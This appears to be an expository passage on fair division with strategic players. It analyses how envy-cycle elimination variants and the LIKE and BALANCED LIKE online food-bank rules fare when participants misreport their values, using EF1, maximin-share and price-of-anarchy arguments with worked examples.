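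Tao and Yang prove that in any deterministic procedure that guarantees more than 1/2-EF1, some player can multiply their value by about 1.5 or more by lying. Lipton and colleagues had already proved that a procedure can't be truthful if it always finds an envy-free allocation when one exists. Their example has two larger goods and 100 eggs, which are worth 0.2 in total to each player. Each player gets the larger good they prefer, and the eggs balance the shares. A player who claims to care less about their larger good can demand more eggs, just as a player of Adjusted Winner can demand more compensation.

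### Four versions, and equilibria that don't exist

When players are honest, EF1 holds regardless of which unenvied player comes next and which good they get, but both choices matter when players are selfish. *Envy Cycle Elimination with Strategic Agents* compares four versions of the procedure in which players submit all their values in advance.

| Version | Who goes next among unenvied players | Which good they get |
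| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | The first in a fixed order | The next on a fixed list |
| Priority | Players who envy someone, then the fixed order | The next on a fixed list |
| Best-Item | As in Priority | The one they reported as most valuable |
| Preferred-Item | As in Priority | The highest on a separate wish list |

In the last version, the wish list doesn't have to match the reported values, so players can choose which goods to ask for without changing whom they appear to envy.

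Honesty is an equilibrium in all four versions when all players want the same goods, value each of them equally, and can divide them evenly. If one player got more than an equal number by lying, some honest player would have at least two fewer goods than the liar, which would violate EF1 according to the honest player's report.

Slightly different cases may have no pure equilibrium. Suppose Alice and Bob value three goods equally and use Best-Item. Alice goes first and takes her reported favourite.

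- Bob can secure two goods by reporting 1 for the good Alice takes and 0.5 for each of the others. He gets one of them, still appears to envy her and gets the other.
- Alice can secure two goods by claiming to want only Bob's reported second choice. If Bob values it at all, he then takes his own first choice and stops envying her. Alice gets the third good because she is first in the order. If he reports no value for his second choice, he never envies her for it and she gets another good straight away.

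There are only three goods, so one player always has fewer than two and can do better by changing their report.

Standard and Priority can lack a pure equilibrium with two players and four goods, if both players value three goods equally and don't want the first one on the list. For example, if Alice is honest, Bob can report values of 0, 1, 0.5 and 0.6. Alice gets the first two goods, and Bob appears to envy her until he has the last two, so he gets two of the three valuable goods. Whatever either player reports, the other can secure two of these three goods. They can't both have two, so one of them can always gain by changing their report. Preferred-Item has a pure equilibrium in both of these cases, but it isn't known whether it always has one, even for two players.

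### What a best response guarantees

Because equilibria may not exist, the paper studies a single player who best responds to any reports from the others. Any guarantee for such a player also applies to every player in a pure equilibrium. The table shows the guarantees for additive valuations, measured by the player's true values.

| Players | Standard | Priority | Best-Item | Preferred-Item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
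| 2 | EF1 | EF1 | 1/2-EF1 | EF1 |
| 3 | None | Unknown | 1/3-EF1 | 1/3-EF1 |
| 4 or more | None | None | None | None |

For two players, the proof of EF1 uses one extreme lie. Suppose Bob's best response gives him a value of $u$, and Alice ends up with a bundle worth more than $u$ to him. Let $B$ be the first bundle whose value to Bob rose above $u$ during the procedure, and let $k$ be the good whose addition raised it above $u$. Suppose Bob had instead reported an enormous value for $k$. In every version except Best-Item, this changes nothing until someone gets $k$.

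If Bob held $B$, the lie would let him keep it and get more than $u$, which is impossible because his original report was a best response. So Alice must have held it. With the lie, Bob would envy her for as long as she had $B$, so her bundle couldn't grow. A swap would again give him more than $u$, so he must instead get every good outside $B$, and those goods must be worth at most $u$ to him. But his original report already gives him goods worth $u$ from outside $B$, so anything Alice got after $B$ was complete is worth nothing to him. Without $k$, her bundle is therefore worth at most $u$ to him, as EF1 requires.

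In Best-Item, the lie would make Bob take $k$ at his first opportunity, which changes the earlier steps. Comparing his best response with honest reporting gives the weaker guarantee of 1/2-EF1, and it isn't known whether full EF1 holds.

The guarantees weaken gradually if players fall slightly short of a best response. For example, if a player gets at least 90% of the most they could, the guarantee for two players falls from EF1 to about 0.82-EF1. For *subadditive* valuations, where two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values, the guarantee is 1/2-EF1 for two players in all versions and 1/4-EF1 for three players in Best-Item and Preferred-Item.

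### When at most one good is worth more than the player's bundle

With three or more players, comparing a player's best response with honesty gives a guarantee in all four versions, but only if at most one good is worth more to the player than their whole bundle. Let $u$ again be Bob's value. If he were honest, he would get at most $u$, and the allocation would be EF1 by his true values. Removing one good from each of the other $n-1$ bundles would leave every bundle worth at most $u$ to him, so the remaining goods are worth at most $nu$ in total.

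After Bob's actual report, however, all $n-1$ of those goods could be in Alice's bundle. EF1 removes only the most valuable one. Under the condition above, each of the other $n-2$ is worth at most $u$. The remaining goods are worth at most $nu$, and Bob already has $u$ of that. So Alice's bundle after the removal is worth at most

$$(n-1)u+(n-2)u=(2n-3)u,$$

and the allocation is $\frac{1}{2n-3}$-EF1 for Bob. This is 1/3-EF1 for three players and 1/5-EF1 for four. The argument gives the same bound if some of the $n-1$ goods are in Bob's own bundle.

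For three players, the condition isn't necessary when players take goods of their choice. If two goods are each worth more to Carol than her bundle, she must be third in the order, with Alice and Bob taking those goods in the first two steps whatever she reports. Bundles never merge, so the two goods stay in separate bundles. If Carol claimed to want only those two goods, she would envy both holders until she got one of the goods in a swap or received all the other goods. She can't get more than $u$, so all the other goods together are worth at most $u$ to her, and the allocation is fully EF1 from her point of view.

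Under Standard, the guarantee can fail with just three players and two goods. Suppose only Carol wants the goods, and she values them equally. Alice gets the first. If Carol appears to envy Alice, the second goes to Bob, who is ahead of Carol in the order. Otherwise, it goes to Alice. Carol gets nothing either way, so showing or hiding envy in her report are both best responses, but if she hides it, Alice ends up with both goods. Under Priority, Carol would get the second good if she appeared to envy Alice.

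### Four players in equilibrium

With a fourth player, the same thing can happen in all four versions, and even in a pure equilibrium. In the paper's construction, Alice, Bob, Carol and Dan share a piano, a quilt and a rug, in that order on the fixed list.

| | True values: piano, quilt, rug | Reported values | Wish list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | 5, 1, 2 | 10, 1, 2 | Piano, quilt, rug |
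| Bob | 1, 5, 2 | 4, 2, 1 | Quilt, rug, piano |
| Carol | 1, 2, 0 | 2, 0, 1 | Piano, rug, quilt |
| Dan | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 0, 2 | Rug, piano, quilt |

Alice gets the piano, and all the others appear to envy her. Bob is next and gets the quilt. He still appears to envy Alice, while Carol and Dan claim that the quilt is worthless. Nobody appears to envy Bob, so he gets the rug as well. Dan has nothing, and he actually values Bob's bundle at 2 even without the rug, so the allocation isn't $\alpha$-EF1 for any positive $\alpha$.

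Dan can't gain by changing his report. If he reports enough value for the quilt to appear to envy Bob, the rug goes to Carol, who is ahead of him in the order. The others can't gain either. Alice would need the piano and another good, but no report gets her both. Bob already has everything except the piano, which Alice won't give up. Carol could get only the rug, which she doesn't want.

The sum of the players' values is higher in this equilibrium than under honest play, because Bob has some use for the rug and Carol doesn't. If each player's values add up to 1, the sum is 1.5 instead of 1.25, and Dan gets nothing in either case.

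The example depends on Dan being indifferent. If he reported that he wanted the quilt, Alice, Bob and Carol would get one good each, which is EF1. The paper therefore rules out a guarantee for *every* best response, but each player might still always have *some* best response that is approximately fair. The example also depends on Carol falsely reporting that the quilt is worth nothing. In Best-Item and Preferred-Item, if all the other players report a positive value for every good, any best response guarantees at least $\frac1{2n-2}$-EF1, or 1/6-EF1 for four players. The first players then get one good each, so the goods that a later player values most end up in separate bundles. Round-robin's pure equilibria are always at least 1/2-EF1 without this condition, though the claim that they are all fully EF1 turned out to be false for three or more players.

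### Why the maximin share survives

A player's *maximin share* is the value they could secure by dividing the goods into $n$ bundles and receiving the worst one. Dan's is zero, because dividing three goods into four bundles leaves one empty. So the allocation gives him his maximin share even though it fails EF1 badly.

EF1 depends on how the other players' goods are divided among them. Dan's report can't change what he gets, but it determines whether Bob or Carol gets the rug, and a selfish player doesn't care which. A player's maximin share depends only on his own values and the number of players. So, as with proportional shares of a cake, a player who best-responds gets at least the fraction of his maximin share that he would be guaranteed by reporting honestly.

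In every version, an honest player gets at least $1/n$ of their maximin share. As before, we can remove some $n-1$ goods so that the rest are together worth at most $n$ times what the honest player receives. At least one of the $n$ bundles in the player's own maximin partition loses no goods, so the remaining goods are worth at least the maximin share. This argument also works for subadditive valuations.

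With additive valuations, choosing goods gives a better guarantee. In Best-Item and Preferred-Item, a best response secures at least

$$\frac{n}{2n-1}$$

of the maximin share. This is 67% for two players and 57% for four, and it never falls below half. Suppose Bob is honest and gets $w$. If a rival's bundle contains at least two goods he wants, it was worth at most $w$ to him before the last of them arrived. That last good was available when he first chose, so it is also worth at most $w$, and the whole bundle is worth at most $2w$. A rival's bundle with only one good he wants may be worth much more, but that good takes up only one of his imaginary bundles. If $x$ players remain after setting aside those rivals, the remaining goods are worth at least $x$ maximin shares and at most $w+2(x-1)w$. Bob therefore gets at least $x/(2x-1)$ of his maximin share, and this fraction is smallest when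 $x=n$.

For an honest player, this bound can't be improved. Suppose Alice values two books at 1 each and two prints at almost nothing, while Bob values each book at 1 and each print at 2. Bob could divide the goods into two bundles worth 3 each, so his maximin share is 3. If both are honest, Alice takes a book and Bob a print. Alice then takes the other book. Bob now values her bundle at 2, the same as his own, so he still doesn't envy her and she gets the other print too. Bob is left with 2, two-thirds of his maximin share.

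But Bob could do better by claiming that Alice's first book is worth 3. He would still appear to envy her after taking a print, so he would get the other print as well, for a total of 4. It isn't known whether a player who gives a best response can ever end up with as little as the guarantee allows.

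## Allocating donated food as it arrives: loss from selfishness and loss from the rule

Envy-cycle elimination hands out goods one at a time, but it can later make players swap bundles. A food bank can't swap food that a charity has already served. Aleksandrov, Aziz and colleagues (2015) came across this problem while helping Food Bank Australia with its deliveries, and they study it in *Online Fair Division*. Donations arrive throughout the day, and the food bank must give each one to a charity before it knows what will come next. No money changes hands, and the charities only say whether they want each item.

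### Two rules

Under the *LIKE* rule, the food bank draws at random among the charities that ask for an item. Under *BALANCED LIKE*, it draws only among those that have received the fewest items so far.

LIKE can leave an unlucky charity with nothing. If two charities both want the same five items, there is a 1 in 16 chance that one gets all five. With $n$ charities, BALANCED LIKE guarantees each charity at least one item for every $n$ it asks for, because a charity loses an item only to a charity that has no more items than it does.

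In most of the examples below, an item is worth 1 to a charity that wants it and 0 to one that doesn't. A charity's value is the number of wanted items it receives, so total values differ between charities, unlike in earlier sections. Because the draws are random, egalitarian welfare here means the *expected* value of the worst-off charity. The charities know what will arrive and what the others want, and they choose all their requests in advance.

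### Requests that cost nothing

Suppose there are $n$ items and each of the $n$ charities wants a different one. If they ask honestly, each gets its item. But under LIKE, every charity asking for everything is also an equilibrium. Each has only a $1/n$ chance of getting the item it wants, and it can't improve that chance by dropping its other requests, because the draws are separate. The worst-off charity's expected value falls from 1 to $1/n$, and the charities' total falls from $n$ to 1.

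This is no longer an equilibrium under BALANCED LIKE, although Aleksandrov and colleagues claim it is. The charity that wants the last item could get it for certain by asking for nothing else, because every other charity would already have received something. A different equilibrium produces the same egalitarian loss. If every charity asks for the first item as well as its own, the charity that wants the first item has only a $1/n$ chance of getting it. The others still get what they want, so they have no reason to stop asking for the first item.

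Asking for unwanted food is a best response only because it is free. Aleksandrov and colleagues therefore assume that asking for an item, or taking delivery of it, has a tiny cost. This makes honest play the only pure equilibrium under LIKE. Asking for an unwanted item now has a cost and no benefit, while asking for a wanted item always gives a charity at least a $1/n$ chance of getting it, where $n$ is the number of charities. With ten charities, asking for an item worth 1 is worthwhile if asking costs less than 0.1.

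### A large loss under honest play

Even with this cost, LIKE's egalitarian price of anarchy is $n$. Suppose $n$ charities share $n^2$ items. The first charity wants only the first $n$ items, while the others want everything. The best allocation gives each charity $n$ items that it wants. Under LIKE, the first charity has a $1/n$ chance of getting each of the $n$ items it wants, so it gets only one on average. The table shows the result for five charities and 25 items.

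| | First charity | Each of the other four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best allocation | 5 | 5 |
| LIKE, honest play | 1 | 6 |

As with other proportional procedures, the egalitarian and utilitarian losses are each at most $n$, because a charity that asks honestly can expect at least $1/n$ of its total value. If every wanted item is worth 1, there is no utilitarian loss, because every item goes to a charity that wants it.

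The example depends on comparing charities by the number of items they get. If we instead scale each charity's values to add up to 1, as in earlier sections, the first five items are worth 0.2 each to the first charity and 0.04 each to the others. The worst-off charity then expects 0.2 under LIKE, and no fixed allocation can do better.

Losses on that scale are large in other examples too. If the two halves of the cake in the running example are separate items, Alice and Bob each ask for both and expect 0.5 instead of 0.9. When $n$ charities each value a different item very highly and the rest only very slightly, the loss approaches a factor of $n$ on all three measures. LIKE can't prevent this because the food bank learns only whether a charity wants an item, not how much.

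### Separating the two losses

Comparing both outcomes with the truthful benchmark separates the effect of the rule from the effect of strategy:

$$\frac{\text{best}}{\text{equilibrium}}=\frac{\text{best}}{\text{honest play}}\times\frac{\text{honest play}}{\text{equilibrium}}.$$

The first factor on the right is the loss due to the rule, and the second is the loss due to strategy. When the charities ask for items they don't want, LIKE loses a factor of $n$ entirely through strategy, and a tiny penalty for asking prevents this loss. In the example with $n^2$ items, the same loss comes entirely from the rule, so discouraging manipulation would not reduce it.

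### Waiting for a better item

Under BALANCED LIKE, a charity can gain by turning down food it wants, because receiving an item puts it at a disadvantage in later draws. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each run a charity, and bread, milk and rice arrive in that order. Alice wants all three, Bob wants the bread and the rice, and Carol wants only the milk.

If Alice gets the bread, Carol gets the milk and Bob gets the rice, because neither of them has anything yet, and Alice ends up with one item. If Bob gets the bread, Alice and Carol draw for the milk. If Alice wins, she and Bob draw for the rice, and if she loses, she gets the rice for certain, so she expects 5/4 items when Bob gets the bread. If she asks for the bread, she has an even chance of getting it, so she expects only 9/8.

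| | Alice | Bob | Carol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest play | 1.125 | 1.125 | 0.75 |
| Alice doesn't ask for the bread | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 |

If asking carries a tiny penalty, the second row is the only pure equilibrium. The best allocation gives everyone one item, so egalitarian welfare falls by a factor of 2 overall. The rule accounts for a factor of 4/3 and strategic play for a factor of 3/2.

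Aleksandrov and colleagues prove that honesty is always a best response under BALANCED LIKE if there are only two charities and every wanted item is worth 1. They also point out that a cautious charity that doesn't know what will arrive might not risk waiting.

### When waiting helps the worst-off

In another example, strategic play increases egalitarian welfare. Six items arrive in order. Alice wants items 1, 2 and 3, Bob wants 1, 3, 5 and 6, and Carol wants 1, 2, 4 and 6. If asking for an item carries a tiny penalty, Alice doesn't ask for item 1 in the only pure equilibrium.

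| | Alice | Bob | Carol | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest play | 1.083 | 2.5 | 2.417 | 6 |
| Equilibrium | 1.125 | 2.5 | 2.375 | 6 |

The paper labels the two figures in Alice's example, 13/12 and 9/8, as utilitarian welfare, but they are egalitarian welfare. The utilitarian welfare is 6 in both cases. The best allocation gives everyone two items, which happens only if Bob gets item 1 and Alice then gets items 2 and 3. Alice raises the chance of this allocation from 1/12 to 1/8 by leaving item 1 to the others.

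Waiting can help more when charities value items differently. Aleksandrov and Walsh give an example in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Online Fair Division* where one charity values the first item at 1 and the second at 2, while the other values them the other way round. If both ask for both items, each expects 1.5. In equilibrium, the charity that prefers the second item waits for it, and both get 2. The same thing happens in the running example, where BALANCED LIKE gives Alice and Bob 0.9 each in equilibrium, compared with 0.5 under LIKE.

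The table splits the egalitarian loss in each of these examples. A factor below 1 means that strategy helped the worst-off charity.

| Example | Loss from the rule | Loss from strategy | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIKE, everyone asks for everything | 1 | $n$ | $n$ |
| LIKE, $n^2$ items | $n$ | 1 | $n$ |
| BALANCED LIKE, three items | 1.33 | 1.5 | 2 |
| BALANCED LIKE, six items | 1.85 | 0.96 | 1.78 |
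| BALANCED LIKE, two items with different values | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1 |

### How bad BALANCED LIKE can be

The example with $n^2$ items shows that BALANCED LIKE's egalitarian price of anarchy is also at least $n$. While the other charities keep asking, the first charity gets only one of the $n$ items it wants, and it can't get a second by waiting. If every wanted item is worth 1 and every charity wants at least $n$ items, the loss is less than a factor of $2n$, because a charity that plays honestly is sure to get at least one item for every $n$ it wants.

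For the utilitarian price, Aleksandrov and colleagues give a lower bound of almost $n$, but their proof has a gap. In their example, each charity cares almost entirely about a different item. The proof treats honest play as an equilibrium, though the charity that wants the last item would do better to wait for it. A simpler example proves the bound if total values can differ between charities. Suppose there is one item, worth 1 to one charity and almost nothing to the others. They all ask for it, so the charity that values it at 1 has only a $1/n$ chance of getting it.

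Honest play can be much worse than equilibrium by the utilitarian measure. Suppose Alice values some biscuits at 1 and a crate of meat at 9, while Bob wants only the meat and values it at 1. The biscuits arrive first. If Alice honestly asks for them, Bob gets the meat and the sum is 2 out of a possible 10. If she waits for the meat instead, she has an even chance of getting it, and the expected sum is 5. The rule alone, with honest play, loses a factor of 5, and strategic play reduces the loss to a factor of 2. Raising Alice's value for the meat increases the loss under honest play without limit, while the loss in equilibrium stays at a factor of 2. But waiting wastes the biscuits and halves Bob's expected value.

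Aleksandrov and colleagues also computed every pure equilibrium for random examples with up to five charities and ten items, assuming a tiny penalty for asking for an item. BALANCED LIKE produced higher egalitarian welfare than LIKE, whether charities were honest or strategic. When every wanted item was worth 1, strategic play often raised egalitarian welfare slightly, even in the worst equilibrium. When values depended on how charities ranked the items, strategic play helped less and sometimes lowered egalitarian welfare.

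Charities may struggle to find these equilibria. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Online Fair Division* proves that finding one under BALANCED LIKE is NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to work in every case. There can also be exponentially many equilibria, and the paper leaves open whether one always exists.

### The cost of not knowing what comes next

The best allocation in these comparisons uses information the food bank doesn't have when it makes each decision. Aleksandrov and Walsh (2020), in *Most Competitive Mechanisms in Online Fair Division*, prove that no rule that decides immediately can guarantee the worst-off charity more than $1/n$ of the best possible value. Suppose all $n$ charities want the first item. Any rule must give some charity at most a $1/n$ chance of getting it. That charity may want nothing else, while each of the others wants a different later item. Its expected value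 is then at most $1/n$, although giving it the first item would have allowed every charity to get a value of 1.

LIKE therefore has the best possible worst-case guarantee for egalitarian welfare. A rule could do better only if it had some information about future donations or if the order of arrival were more favourable. *Online Algorithms for the Santa Claus Problem* (Hajiaghayi, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2022) shows that when items arrive in random order, a rule can come as close as we like to the best egalitarian welfare, provided that the best allocation gives everyone enough. This rule uses the true values, so the result doesn't cover strategic charities.

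LIKE does better when charities want different things. Neoh and Teh (2026), in *Closing Gaps in Online Fair Division*, study how close it comes to PROP1 under honest play. If at most $\kappa$ charities want any one item, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every charity gets at least a fraction of order

$$\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{n}{\kappa\log(n/\delta)}\Big\}$$

of what PROP1 requires. Drawing among all the charities, including those that don't want the item, guarantees only a fraction of order $1/\log(n/\delta)$, however few charities want each item.

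### Sharing one resource over many rounds

The loss is much smaller if the players have similar needs that vary unpredictably from day to day. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Allocation via Dynamic Max-min Fairness* (Fikioris, Banerjee and Tardos, 2023) studies research groups that share a resource such as a telescope. In each round, the telescope goes to the group that has used it least often among those that ask, as under BALANCED LIKE. Each group's value for the telescope is drawn independently each round from a distribution that is the same for all groups.

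Suppose a group asks only in the $1/n$ of rounds that it values most. Let $B$ be the fraction of rounds in which the group is blocked, meaning that it wouldn't get the telescope even if it asked. The others can't predict when the group will need the telescope, so it wins a fraction $(1-B)/n$ of all rounds. The rule also ensures that, in the long run, a group wins at least one round for every $n-1$ in which it is blocked. Therefore

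$$\frac{1-B}{n}\ge\frac{B}{n-1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad 1-B\ge\frac{n}{2n-1}.$$

The group therefore gets more than half of the value it would get from using the telescope in all of its best $1/n$ of rounds. No allocation can give the groups more than that full value on average, so the utilitarian price of anarchy is at most $2-1/n$, apart from a small error that disappears over many rounds.

Groups can often guarantee themselves more by asking more frequently. With 200 groups and values distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, a group that asks in its best 10% of rounds is guaranteed at least 90% of its ideal value, whatever the others do. The price of anarchy is then at most 1.11 and approaches 1 as the number of groups grows.
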